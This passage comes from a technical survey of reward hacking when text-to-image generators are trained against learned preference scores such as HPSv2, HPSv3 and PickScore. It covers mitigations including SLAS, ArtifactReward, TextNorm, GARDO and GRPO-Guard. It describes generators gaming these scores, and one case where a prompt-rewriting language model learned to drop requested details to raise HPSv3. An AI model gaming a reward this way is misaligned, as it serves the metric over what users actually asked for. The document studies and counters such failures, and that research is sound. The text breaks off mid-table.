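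Two studies of language models agree. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* found that leaving out the division improved both quality and diversity when the reward came from a Bradley–Terry preference model, but made little difference when the reward was accurate and marked answers right or wrong. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) found that training without the division improved faster and reached a higher peak.

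Sun and colleagues go further and make small gaps count for even less. Their method, SLAS, uses

advantage = sign(Δr) · |Δr|^(1 + γ),

where Δr is the image's score minus the group mean and γ is a positive number. With an invented γ of 0.5, the best image of the wide group would count about 250 times as much as that of the narrow one. SLAS then divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which keeps the updates to a manageable size without putting every prompt on an equal footing.

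Sun and colleagues compared SLAS with DanceGRPO on FLUX, using HPSv2.1 and CLIP as rewards for both. The second and third rows come from UniGenBench++, an expanded version of UniGenBench.

| Benchmark | FLUX.1-dev | DanceGRPO | SLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 66% | 54% | 67% |
| UniGenBench++, short prompts | 61.1 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| UniGenBench++, long prompts | 69.2 | 65.7 | 68.3 |

SLAS reached a higher HPSv2.1 score than DanceGRPO while losing less prompt content. This is better evidence for the amplification theory than anything in *Pref-GRPO*, because the two runs used the same rewards and differed only in how they calculated advantages. SLAS still scored ten points below the original FLUX on counting in GenEval, and on long prompts the share of correctly written text fell from 36% to 30%. Sun and colleagues suggest that HPSv2's mostly short training prompts caused the losses on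 long ones.

SLAS assumes that large score gaps are trustworthy. If a flaw in HPSv2 can add several points to a bad image, SLAS would reinforce such images more strongly than standard GRPO does.

Coarser scores are another way to ignore small gaps. *AR-GRPO* (2025) adds versions of HPSv2 and CLIP that take only three values (0.5, 1 and 1.5), so images with nearly equal scores usually tie. It also keeps the original scores in the reward, so small gaps still have some effect. Xue and colleagues tried a reward of 1 for any image scoring above 0.28 on HPSv2.1 and 0 for the rest. The generator learned to pass the threshold. An advantage of this kind of reward is that it stops pushing the generator once every image passes, but their reward curves don't show whether it prevents oversaturation.

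### Four rewards, four patterns of gain and loss

Hong and colleagues studied how the choice of reward affects what goes wrong in training. They trained Janus-Pro-1B, a DeepSeek image generator that builds an image token by token, as a language model builds a sentence. The HPSv2 problems therefore also occur outside diffusion and flow models.

They trained three versions of the image generator, each with a different reward: HPSv2 (which they call HPS), an object detector called Grounding DINO, and ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. They trained a fourth version with HPS and the detector together. Training lasted about 3,000 steps, and they tracked eight metrics throughout.

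| Training reward | Clearly rose | Clearly fell |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetic score | Object detection, ORM's prompt match |
| Object detection | Object detection | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA |
| ORM | ORM's prompt match | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA |
| HPS and object detection | HPS and object detection, more moderately | No clear fall reported |

PickScore, UnifiedReward and VQAScore (another measure of prompt match) did not rise consistently under any of the rewards. Each reward mostly improved the metrics most similar to it, which suggests that the generator was learning to produce what that reward scores highly instead of becoming better overall.

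Training on HPS produced images with vivid colours, dramatic lighting and elaborate backgrounds, but they were often oversaturated and had misplaced objects. Training on object detection or ORM produced plain scenes with centred objects, less variety and less realism. Combining HPS with detection gave steadier results, but the images still looked oversaturated.

The evidence that training on HPS makes images lose prompt content is incomplete, because Hong and colleagues plot each metric for only one kind of prompt. They plot object detection for spatial prompts and ORM for colour prompts. Both metrics could fall less on other kinds of prompt, although the larger Janus-Pro-7B showed similar trends.

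The HPS charts stop at step 1,200 because the metrics began to collapse soon afterwards. It is unclear whether the HPS score collapsed too. If it did, the late failure was a breakdown in training rather than over-optimisation, which would have kept the HPS score rising while the images got worse, as happened with FLUX in *Pref-GRPO*.

### Why malformed objects spread

All four rewards also led to malformed objects. Hong and colleagues found bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with the head of a bear.

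The team's artefact test uses 202 pairs of clean and flawed images, and a tie counts as half correct. The full results help explain why training didn't remove these faults.

| Reward or metric | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Object detection | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
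| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| MANIQA (an image-quality metric) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |

HPS's accuracy has a margin of error of about seven points, so its slight lead over chance could be luck. Object detection and ORM usually gave both images the same score, which makes sense because an image of a person with three arms still contains a person. The aesthetic score and MANIQA did significantly worse than chance, so they tended to score the flawed image higher.

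If a reward ignores malformed objects, training can make them more common. GRPO reinforces a whole image, including features that didn't affect its score. If the most colourful image in a group happens to have an extra arm, training makes both the colour and the arm more likely. Extra arms may also become more common by chance, because nothing in the reward pushes the generator back towards normal anatomy.

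The faults spread faster if they tend to occur alongside features that raise the score. Crowded, elaborate scenes, for example, probably contain more malformed objects than plain ones. If HPS gives such scenes even slightly higher scores, the generator will produce them more often, and malformed objects will become more common too.

Some individual errors are large. Hong and colleagues show one pair for the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster" in which HPS scored the clean image 0.227 and the flawed one 0.290, a gap of more than six points on the usual scale. A method like SLAS, which relies most on large gaps, would strongly reinforce the flawed image. The paper prints four example pairs, including this one, and HPS scored the flawed image higher in all four, so they are not typical of the full set.

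### ArtifactReward

The team's remedy, ArtifactReward, adds a separate reward for images without such faults. It asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, whether the image contains unrealistic artefacts, and calculates

ArtifactReward = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no)),

where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities the model assigns to each answer. If it gives "no" a probability of 0.6 and "yes" 0.2, the reward is 0.75.

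The team didn't retrain Qwen. Instead, they improved the wording of the question automatically, using about 200 labelled images:

1. Qwen answers the current version of the question for every image.
2. A language model looks at some of the mistakes and suggests what is wrong with the wording.
3. It writes new versions, and the program keeps those that assign the highest probability to the correct labels.
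4. The process repeats with the surviving versions.

The first version asked only whether the image had unrealistic-looking artefacts. The final version asks about odd lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles and surreal elements, since a prompt may ask for a creature with three arms.

ArtifactReward was right on 80% of the 202 pairs, well ahead of any other score. The figure may be too high because the images used to refine the question seem to come from the same collection.

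Hong and colleagues then retrained Janus-Pro-1B with ArtifactReward added to each of the other rewards. They tested the resulting models on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some knowledge of the world. For example, "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" should produce mooncakes. GPT-4o rates each image for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality, which have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in the overall score.

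| Training reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetic quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.278 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.359 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.380 |
| Object detection | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.329 |
| Object detection + ArtifactReward | 0.315 | 0.555 | 0.507 | 0.382 |
| ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.506 | 0.370 |
| ORM + ArtifactReward | 0.334 | 0.560 | 0.510 | 0.396 |
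| HPS and object detection | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.379 |
| HPS and object detection + ArtifactReward | 0.334 | 0.577 | 0.521 | 0.401 |

ArtifactReward improved realism in every case, by 0.085 to 0.145. When combined with HPS, it hardly changed consistency, so it repaired malformed objects far more than missing content. It also lowered the aesthetic rating in both versions that used HPS, probably because the colours became less intense. This drop isn't necessarily a loss, given how much HPS exaggerates colour.

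These ratings come from GPT-4o, and the extra reward comes from another vision-language model. Both models may miss some of the same faults, so the real improvement could be smaller. ArtifactReward is also a fixed proxy, so a generator trained on it for long enough might learn to produce artefacts that Qwen doesn't detect.

### When HPS training improves fidelity

The WISE results complicate the claim that training on HPS makes images lose prompt content. Training on HPS alone raised Janus-Pro-1B's consistency score from 0.242 to 0.296, although its object-detection and ORM prompt-match scores had fallen during training. Its realism score also rose, even though Hong and colleagues describe the images as unrealistic.

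The amount of training is probably part of the explanation. The version tested on WISE presumably predates the collapse that followed step 1,200. At that earlier stage, clearer objects may still have helped the generator more than exaggerated colour hurt it.

The strength of the original generator seems to matter too. When the team repeated the experiment with Janus-Pro-7B, training on HPS lowered consistency from 0.434 to 0.416 and realism from 0.547 to 0.475. *DanceGRPO* reports the same split between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX, probably for the same reason.

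The result also depends on how one measures fidelity. Hong and colleagues used two further benchmarks, LLM4LLM and EvalAlign, which both rely on fine-tuned models as judges.

| Measure | 1B before | 1B after HPS | 7B before | 7B after HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WISE, consistency | 0.242 | 0.296 | 0.434 | 0.416 |
| LLM4LLM, match to the prompt | 0.506 | 0.507 | 0.542 | 0.521 |
| EvalAlign, faithfulness | 0.764 | 0.757 | 0.869 | 0.854 |

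HPS training improved the smaller model's fidelity on one benchmark, left it unchanged on another and slightly reduced it on the third. The larger model's scores fell on all three. EvalAlign's faithfulness score also covers whether objects look physically plausible, so malformed limbs can lower it even when everything in the prompt is present. Adding ArtifactReward raised the larger model's EvalAlign score to 1.068, far above where it started, but its WISE consistency score recovered only to 0.426 and its LLM4LLM prompt-match score to 0.528, both still below the untrained model's scores.

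## TextNorm, GARDO and GRPO-Guard: limiting trust in the score

Developers can keep the preference model and limit how much training relies on it, rather than change the reward itself as pairwise judges and ArtifactReward do. TextNorm discounts an image's score if the image would score about as well for a different prompt. GARDO restrains the generator only on images whose scores look suspicious. GRPO-Guard repairs a safeguard that limits the size of each update.

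### TextNorm: checking the score against nearby prompts

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, first measured how often scores differed from human judgements of whether an image matches its prompt. Their benchmark, TIA2, has 550 prompts, each with 50 images generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1. The set includes 100 mixed prompts from existing collections, 150 prompts for one to six of the same object ("four deer") and 300 for two different objects ("a cat and a dog"). Three annotators labelled each image good or bad according to how well it matched the prompt, considering image quality only where it affected the match. By majority vote, only 42% of the images were good.

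The table gives the chance that a good image scores higher than a bad one made for the same prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Score | Mixed prompts | Counting | Two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 (matches images to text) | 0.683 | 0.565 | 0.613 |
| CLIP | 0.671 | 0.595 | 0.717 |
| ImageReward | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.774 |
| PickScore | 0.747 | 0.731 | 0.785 |
| TextNorm | 0.788 | 0.807 | 0.844 |

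PickScore ranked a bad image above a good one 22% to 27% of the time. On counting prompts, its average result fell from 0.87 when the prompt asked for two of something to about 0.58 when it asked for five or six, so a generator trained on PickScore would learn almost nothing about how to draw six teddy bears instead of five. The benchmark results don't include HPSv2.

TextNorm scores the same image against its own prompt and against several contrasting prompts, and computes

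normalised score = exp(s0/τ) / (exp(s0/τ) + exp(s1/τ) + … + exp(sm/τ)).

Here s0 is the score for the real prompt, s1 to sm are the scores for the contrasting prompts, and τ sets how strongly the gaps between scores affect the result. The result is close to 1 if the image scores far higher on the real prompt than on the others. For simple prompts, a rule can generate the contrasting prompts, for example by changing the number of objects. For the rest, Kim and colleagues used GPT-4, with examples of mistakes that image generators often make.

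They publish scores for two images made from the prompt "a deer and an orange". The table shows these scores, with PickScore multiplied by 100. The last row applies the formula with τ = 1.

| Prompt | Image A, PickScore | Image A, ImageReward | Image B, PickScore | Image B, ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A deer and an orange | 23.2 | 1.75 | 22.8 | 0.38 |
| A deer | 20.7 | −0.03 | 22.0 | 1.10 |
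| A deer and two oranges | 23.6 | 0.87 | 22.2 | −0.91 |
| A deer-like orange | 22.1 | 1.45 | 22.2 | 0.13 |
| An orange-like deer | 22.2 | 1.02 | 22.4 | 0.23 |
| Normalised score | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

Image A is probably correct, since ImageReward scores B highest for "a deer" alone. Normalising PickScore turns A's small lead into a tie, because A scores even higher for two oranges than for one. ImageReward does separate the images, and averaging the two normalised scores gives 0.33 for A and 0.26 for B. TextNorm combines both models for this reason, and for some prompts it also subtracts a penalty when they disagree.

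Combining the models seems to matter more than normalising. Over the whole benchmark, PickScore alone reached 0.764. Normalising it with GPT-4's prompts raised that to 0.780, and adding ImageReward raised it to 0.822. Random contrasting prompts lowered the result to 0.641, so the contrasts have to resemble the real prompt. These figures are probably a little high, because the team tuned τ and the disagreement penalty on the same benchmark.

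#### What people thought of the images

Kim and colleagues then trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 to score well on TextNorm, PickScore and ImageReward. They used two methods, fine-tuning on the best 10 of 100 images for each prompt and reinforcement learning with DDPO. Three annotators compared the results on 30 prompts, which seem to be the ones used in training.

After fine-tuning on selected images, TextNorm won about twice as often as it lost on prompt match, with similar or slightly better image quality. After reinforcement learning, it led by even more on prompt match, but its images looked worse than the others. The team suspects this was because the benchmark used to tune TextNorm mainly tested prompt match.

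The formula itself may be another reason. If a glossier look raises an image's score by one point for every prompt, the normalised score stays the same, so training rewards neither adding gloss nor keeping the image attractive. SRPO, from Shen and colleagues, cancels such effects in a similar way by taking the difference between two scores of the same image, but its "realistic" prompt still rewards a particular look.

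TextNorm addresses scores that are too high for images that don't match their prompts, but it doesn't protect the variety of the generator's images. Someone has to write or generate contrasting prompts for every training prompt, and these help only if they cover the mistakes the generator makes. Scoring the additional prompts with PickScore takes little extra compute, because the image's vector doesn't depend on the prompt and can be reused.

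### GARDO: penalising only the suspicious images

A KL penalty on every image, as in *Flow-GRPO*, also slows down improvements that the score judges correctly. *GARDO* applies the penalty only where the score seems untrustworthy. To find such images, it computes

uncertainty = win rate under the training score − average win rate under two other scores,

where an image's win rate is the share of other images in the batch that it beats. The other two scores are the aesthetic score and ImageReward. Suppose an image beats 90% of the batch on the training score but only 20% on the aesthetic score and 30% on ImageReward. Its uncertainty is 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65, which suggests that the training score is too high.

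The penalty initially applies to the 10% of images with the highest uncertainty. This share grows by a tenth when average uncertainty rises above its highest value in the last 20 rounds, and shrinks by a tenth when average uncertainty falls below its lowest. The penalty only pulls the generator back towards a reference model while training on those images. It doesn't correct their scores, so an image with high uncertainty can still have a positive advantage.

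GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current generator whenever the KL passes a small threshold, or after 100 training steps at the latest. This keeps the penalty from growing until it blocks further progress, but means that nothing permanently ties the generator to the base model.

To protect variety, GARDO measures how far each image is from its nearest neighbour in the group, using vectors from the vision network DINOv3. It multiplies positive advantages by this distance and leaves negative ones unchanged. An advantage of 1.2 becomes 0.6 if the distance is 0.5, and 0.12 if the distance is 0.1. An unusual image therefore gets a larger advantage only if it also scores above average, which discourages the generator from making strange images that score poorly.

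#### Results

Most of the experiments train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on rewards for drawing the right objects or text, with PickScore and HPSv3 as held-out evaluators. These are the results after 2,000 steps on the object reward:

| Training | Objects correct | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 95% | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| Penalty on every image | 81% | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
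| GARDO without the diversity rule | 95% | 22.10 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 95% | 22.34 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO learned the task as well as the unpenalised generator and avoided most of the loss on the held-out scores. The ordinary penalty protected those scores better but left the generator well behind on the task. Longer training may close most of that gap, so GARDO's main benefit here is probably speed. In *Flow-GRPO*, a generator with a penalty on every image also reached 95% after longer training, with a PickScore of 22.37, practically the same as GARDO's.

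GARDO's freer training may also help the generator learn things the base model can't do. A generator trained with GARDO on one to nine objects drew exactly ten 38% of the time, compared with 28% for the generator trained without a penalty, 9% for one trained with a strong penalty on every image, and 1% for the base model.

The held-out scores still fell slowly in the text task. Between 600 and 1,400 steps, text accuracy rose from 92% to 96%, while PickScore fell from 22.41 to 22.31 and HPSv3 from 9.75 to 9.51. These changes are small, but we would expect them if the reference model keeps moving.

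GARDO reports higher diversity than the base model, but it measures diversity with the same DINOv3 vectors that it uses in training. The result also depends on the training method. With GARDO added to DiffusionNFT, which works quite differently from GRPO, diversity fell from 21.8 to 14.6, although this was still better than the 11.8 for DiffusionNFT alone.

In one experiment on FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2 as the reward, GARDO raised the score faster than Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty and also did better on held-out scores. Sample images from ordinary GRPO had gained unnecessary detail. The evidence comes from automatic scores and sample images, so it is unclear how much people would prefer GARDO's results.

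The gate may also miss HPSv2's best-known failures. When *Pref-GRPO* trained FLUX on HPSv2 alone, the images lost content from the prompt while their aesthetic score and ImageReward both rose. GARDO uses those same two scores to estimate how uncertain an image's reward is. A garish image that scored highly on all three measures would therefore have low uncertainty and escape the penalty. The gate is better suited to rewards such as text accuracy, which don't measure how the image looks.

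GARDO addresses two problems, the generator moving too far during training and its loss of variety. It addresses wrong scores only when its two auxiliary scores disagree with the training score. Running those scores and DINOv3 adds little computation for images. The paper names dependence on auxiliary models as the method's main limitation, especially for video, where everything takes more computation.

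### GRPO-Guard: clipping that works in one direction

GRPO's clipping should take effect for an image with a positive advantage when ρ, the ratio of a step's new probability to its old one, exceeds 1 + ε. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *GRPO-Guard* that this almost never happens in flow models. In their Flow-GRPO run, no ratios exceeded the upper limit. Many fell below the lower limit, but only at the last denoising step they recorded.

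The clipping limit therefore restrained some updates that make low-scoring images less likely, but none that make high-scoring images more likely. It would not stop the generator from learning to produce images that score highly because of a flaw in the reward.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the downward shift in the log-ratio, which averages −k for an update with a KL divergence of k. But the shift is usually much smaller than the random spread, and the two become equal only at k = 2. The clipping counts are therefore stronger evidence of a problem than the derivation.

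The correction, RatioNorm, is

new log ρ = σ√Δ · (log ρ + k),

where σ√Δ is the amount of fresh noise added at that step. Suppose k = 0.02 and two images have log ratios of −0.22 and 0.18. Adding k gives −0.20 and 0.20, so a symmetrical limit now treats them equally. Multiplying by σ√Δ makes the spread similar across denoising steps, since otherwise the same limit is too tight at steps with little noise and too loose at steps with a lot.

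GRPO-Guard also reweights the steps. In Flow-GRPO, the gradient was about 20 times as large at some steps as at others, and reweighting cut this difference to about 2.5 times. In a test on text rendering, correcting the shift considerably slowed the loss of quality. Evening out the spread slowed it further, though the text reward then rose a little more slowly.

Ping and colleagues argue that this doesn't fix the underlying problem, because even the corrected ratio is a noisy measure of how far the generator has moved. Their method, Flow-DPPO, calculates the exact KL between the old and new versions of each step without additional passes through the network. It blocks an update only if the KL is already over a threshold and the update would increase it. They report that images on FLUX deteriorated less than with GRPO-Guard. Like GRPO-Guard, Flow-DPPO doesn't limit the total distance from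 the base model.

#### How independent is the gold score?

To detect over-optimisation, Wang and colleagues built a "gold score" from HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. They divide each score by the base model's value and average the three results, so the base model gets 1.00. All the runs in this table used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without a KL penalty.

| Training reward | Method | Result on that reward | Gold score |
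|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Flow-GRPO | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Objects | GRPO-Guard | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Text | Flow-GRPO | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Text | GRPO-Guard | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| PickScore | Flow-GRPO | 23.1 | 1.16 |
| PickScore | GRPO-Guard | 23.3 | 1.20 |

On objects and text, the gold score fell well below 1 without GRPO-Guard, in line with the visible damage. With PickScore as the reward, the gold score rose to 1.16 even for ordinary Flow-GRPO, so it did not reflect the clear reward hacking that Wang and colleagues describe in those images. Different seeds produced nearly identical faces, and body proportions were distorted.

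This "gold" score is an average of three more proxies, whereas the gold model in Gao and colleagues' experiments had labelled the proxy's training data and so was the target by definition. Like PickScore, all three proxies learned from human preferences, and HPSv2 also started from CLIP-H. They fail to detect lost variety, as do the metrics in *Flow-GRPO*. The gold score is a reasonable check on an object detector but a weak one on PickScore.

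The way it combines the scores is also questionable. It divides by the base model's value, which is arbitrary because preference scores have no natural zero. ImageReward accounts for about two-thirds of the rise to 1.16, but if its values were all one point higher, the same images would get a gold score of 1.11.

*GDRO* (2026), which introduces another training method, uses UnifiedReward to correct for reward hacking but acknowledges that this can't model the hacking precisely. When Flow-GRPO hacked the object reward, UnifiedReward's rating of prompt match rose. Its ratings of coherence and style could reveal the damage, but an overall average can hide it.

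#### Human ratings and limits

For the object and text rewards, people compared 100 pairs of images from GRPO-Guard and the ordinary methods. They clearly preferred GRPO-Guard for image quality and overall. The human comparison did not cover PickScore, where the gold score is least informative.

GRPO-Guard is meant to keep the image generator from changing too much during training. It adds almost no computation, but it needs its own clipping range and learning rate. Developers can combine it with a KL penalty. When both methods used one in the text task, GRPO-Guard kept a higher gold score than Flow-GRPO, according to the *GRPO-Guard* supplement. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't correct errors in the reward. They suggest trying larger reward models next, though these would slow training because GRPO has to score so many images. Faces in the PickScore samples were more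 varied with GRPO-Guard, but the paper doesn't measure variety across seeds.

### A rival diagnosis: drifting away from natural images

*Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (Han, Liao and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a different root cause of reward hacking. Natural images make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels, and this part is often called a manifold. A pretrained generator has learned to produce images on or near it. Han and colleagues argue that preference training can push the generator's images off the manifold, where they earn a high reward but are no longer natural.

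FlowDPO trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected images. It lowers the generator's prediction error on the preferred image and raises it on the rejected one. Training can raise the error in many ways, some of which lead away from natural images altogether. In a toy problem with points on a curved surface, FlowDPO moved 92% of its points into the preferred region, but at that setting no points remained on the surface. To prevent this, ThermoDPO adds a term that keeps the generator close to the preferred examples. It moved 92.7% of points into the preferred region and kept 92.2% on the surface.

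The image experiments used only preference pairs for text rendering. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FlowDPO raised the text score from 0.59 to 0.70 but lowered HPSv3 from 8.68 to 6.83. ThermoDPO raised both scores, to 0.87 and 9.46. Plain fine-tuning on the preferred images gave a lower text score than ThermoDPO (0.74) but a slightly higher HPSv3 (9.59). In a human comparison on 30 prompts, people generally preferred ThermoDPO's image quality.

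A text reward ignores the rest of the image, so drift is easy to notice. Han and colleagues expect drift to be harder to spot with PickScore, because PickScore rates the whole image, but they didn't test this. Their theory also doesn't explain every failure in PickScore and HPSv2 training. For example, a generator that draws the same flawless, natural-looking face from every seed has lost its variety without leaving the manifold.

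## Newer preference models: HPSv3, HPSv3++ and Arena's five million votes

PickScore and HPSv2 were trained on images made in 2022 and early 2023, and both shrink every picture to 224 pixels across before scoring it. Some of their failures could come from old data and small networks. Since 2025, researchers have trained much larger preference models on more choices between newer images. These models usually predict people's choices better, but the output of generators trained on them still diverges from what people want.

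### HPSv3: more data and a larger network

*HPSv3* introduced a dataset called HPD v3, with 1.08 million images and 1.17 million comparisons. Newer generators, such as FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, made new images for HPSv2's prompts. A vision-language model captioned 57,759 high-quality photographs, and generators made images from the captions, so annotators could compare generated images with good photographs. Another 331,955 images came from Midjourney, a commercial generator whose users pick one image out of four.

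Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair, except for the Midjourney choices. Annotators first had to agree with a panel of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 trial pairs. The team trained only on pairs where confidence in the majority's choice exceeded 95%. This gives cleaner labels but removes the close calls, which reinforcement learning depends on because it compares images from a single generator.

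The instructions told annotators to weigh fine detail, artistry and aesthetics, and not to judge only how well the image matched the text. That may be one reason why HPSv3 scores polished pictures higher even when the prompt specifies something else. Older training data may also contribute. Of the 1.5 million training pairs, 350,000 came from Pick-a-Pic and 250,000 from HPD v2, so about 40% reflect the preferences used to train PickScore and HPSv2.

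HPSv3 is built on Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model that processes the prompt and the image together. It can therefore search the image for what a particular prompt describes, which CLIP's separate image network can't do. It also processes images at a resolution of 448 pixels, which gives it up to four times as many pixels as HPSv2.

HPSv3's training loss reduces the influence of doubtful labels on the model. HPSv3 treats each image's score as a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The predicted probability that people prefer image 1 is the Bradley–Terry probability, averaged over scores drawn from the two images' distributions. If image 1's mean is two points higher, this probability is 88% when both σ values are 0 and about 73% when both are 2. If the annotators chose image 2, the larger σ values lower the loss from 2.1 to 1.3.

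### Accuracy on newer images

HPSv3 is far more accurate than its predecessors on its own test set. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) lists results for that set and for a newer one, Multimodal RewardBench 2:

| Judge | HPD v3 | Multimodal RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 65.3% | 54.7% |
| PickScore | 65.6% | 58.6% |
| HPSv3 | 76.9% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5 | 72.4% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.6% | 75.1% |

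The newer test is *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025). Its text-to-image part has 1,000 pairs of images from recent generators, selected because experts strongly agreed on the winner. People get more than 90% of the pairs right. HPSv3's large lead over PickScore on HPD v3 shrinks to 1.6 points on these newer images, which could be chance. General-purpose models, which were not trained specifically on these preference datasets, do much better.

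In HPSv3's own tests, the gain on HPD v3 needed both the larger network and the new data. A 2-billion-parameter version reached only 66.3%, and the 7-billion-parameter version trained only on HPD v2 reached 66.6%. Allowing for uncertain scores added only 0.6 points on this test set.

The team also says HPSv3 leads to less reward hacking. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with DanceGRPO for 300 steps on each of four scores. The version trained on HPSv2 added meaningless accessories, spots of light and objects that the prompt hadn't mentioned, and the version trained on HPSv3 did much less of this. The evidence is a set of sample images from a weak generator, and in *DanceGRPO* even HPSv2.1 improved a generator that weak.

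### A colour picture for a black-and-white prompt

Lim and Gandelsman (2026), in *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models*, optimised images against HPSv3 without changing the generator's weights. They trained a language model to choose the settings for each image: the prompt text, a negative prompt (what the image should avoid), the guidance scale and the noise schedule. Most of these could change between denoising steps. One set of training runs used HPSv3 as the reward, with a separate run for each setting.

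The table shows how often each judge preferred the new settings to the defaults, so 50% means no difference. Gemini 3 Flash was not used in training these versions. The results appear to cover 240 prompts, which gives a margin of error of about six points.

| Generator | Setting | HPSv3 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Prompt | 65.4% | 37.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Negative prompt | 73.8% | 57.3% |
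| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Guidance scale | 63.3% | 42.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Noise schedule | 47.9% | 52.7% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Prompt | 67.5% | 12.5% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Negative prompt | 42.5% | 65.8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Guidance scale | 65.0% | 47.4% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Noise schedule | 65.8% | 57.9% |

The win rate measured by HPSv3 rose above 50% in six of the eight runs. In four of those six, Gemini chose the images made with default settings more often, though in one case only slightly. The worst result came from rewriting FLUX's prompts, where HPSv3 scored the new images higher two times in three and Gemini chose them one time in eight. A language model that controls the prompt can leave out a request that lowers the score. Lim and Gandelsman report that theirs learned to ignore small but important details in favour of looks.

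They trace this to HPSv3 itself. For a prompt describing a White House hallway with a "vintage black and white film aesthetic", HPSv3 gave a colour image 10.953 and a black-and-white one 9.276. If both scores had no spread, that gap would amount to a prediction that 84% of people prefer the colour image. This is only one example, but it fits the earlier tests in which HPSv3 scored clean pictures higher than the blurred or grainy ones the prompt had specified.

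Gemini is a proxy too, but some human evidence supports it. When Lim and Gandelsman used Gemini's choices as the reward for rewriting prompts, people preferred the resulting images to Stable Diffusion 3.5's defaults 55.8% of the time on ordinary requests. Lim and Gandelsman suggest having a vision-language model check images against the prompt first, so that HPSv3 judges only the looks of those that pass.

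### HPSv3++: separate labels for fidelity and beauty

*HPSv3++* (2026) addresses two gaps in HPSv3's data. The images came mostly from older generators, and none came from generators partway through reinforcement learning. As that training changes a generator's images, a fixed preference model has to score images that look less and less like those it was trained on.

The new dataset, HPD v3++, has about 185,000 prompts with six images each. All the images come from Qwen-Image, a stronger generator than those in HPD v3. Using one generator matches reinforcement learning, which compares images from the same generator. It also prevents a preference model from getting most pairs right just by recognising which image came from the weaker generator.

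For each prompt, annotators picked the best and worst of the six images twice, once for how well they followed the text (objects, counts, positions, lettering) and once for aesthetic quality, which included anatomy and realistic textures. For the HPSv2 team's prompt about a horned cat, annotators could choose a plain cat with horns as the better match and a lovely cat without horns as the better-looking image.

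The team then dropped a pair if both HPSv3 and a vision-language model disagreed with the human label. This probably removed many careless clicks. It may also have removed cases where the annotator was right and both models made the same mistake, which are the most useful cases for training a new preference model. After all cleaning, 95,000 of 145,000 text-following pairs and 117,000 of 164,000 aesthetic pairs remained.

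#### Two training stages

In the first stage, the team trained on the new labels while protecting what the model had learned from HPD v3. At each step they computed the gradient of the loss on new data, g, and on old data, h. If the two pointed in conflicting directions, they used

g − (g · h / |h|²) · h,

which removes the conflicting part. For example, if g = (1, −1) and h = (0, 2), the result is (1, 0).

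The second stage added unlabelled images from four generators, including versions saved during reinforcement learning. The model also received the current training step as an input. The team trained HPSv3++ to spread its scores out because HPSv3's scores bunch together as training proceeds, with the standard deviation within a group falling from 1.07 to 0.82. With HPSv3++, the standard deviation rose from 1.23 to 2.67. But standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so a wider spread has no effect unless the order or relative spacing of the images also improves.

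Accuracy on HPD v3 rose from 76.5% after the first stage to 86.7% after the second. Part of this gain may come from learning which generator made an image, because the second stage also trained the model to rank images from different generators. Recognising the generator can't explain the rise from 79.8% to 88.1% on the text-following pairs, since those images all came from Qwen-Image. That rise is more puzzling because the labelled data in the second stage covered only aesthetics.

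HPSv3++ uses labels that rate fidelity and beauty separately, but it combines them into a single score, so a generator can still make up for missing content with better looks.

#### Training generators on it

The team trained three generators with Flow-GRPO on HPSv3 and on HPSv3++. The GenEval figures are higher than in most other papers, so they are best compared only with each other. The last column omits SDXL because its starting CLIP score is the same as Qwen-Image's, probably by mistake.

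| Generator | Reward | GenEval at start | Best GenEval | GenEval at step 500 | CLIP score, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
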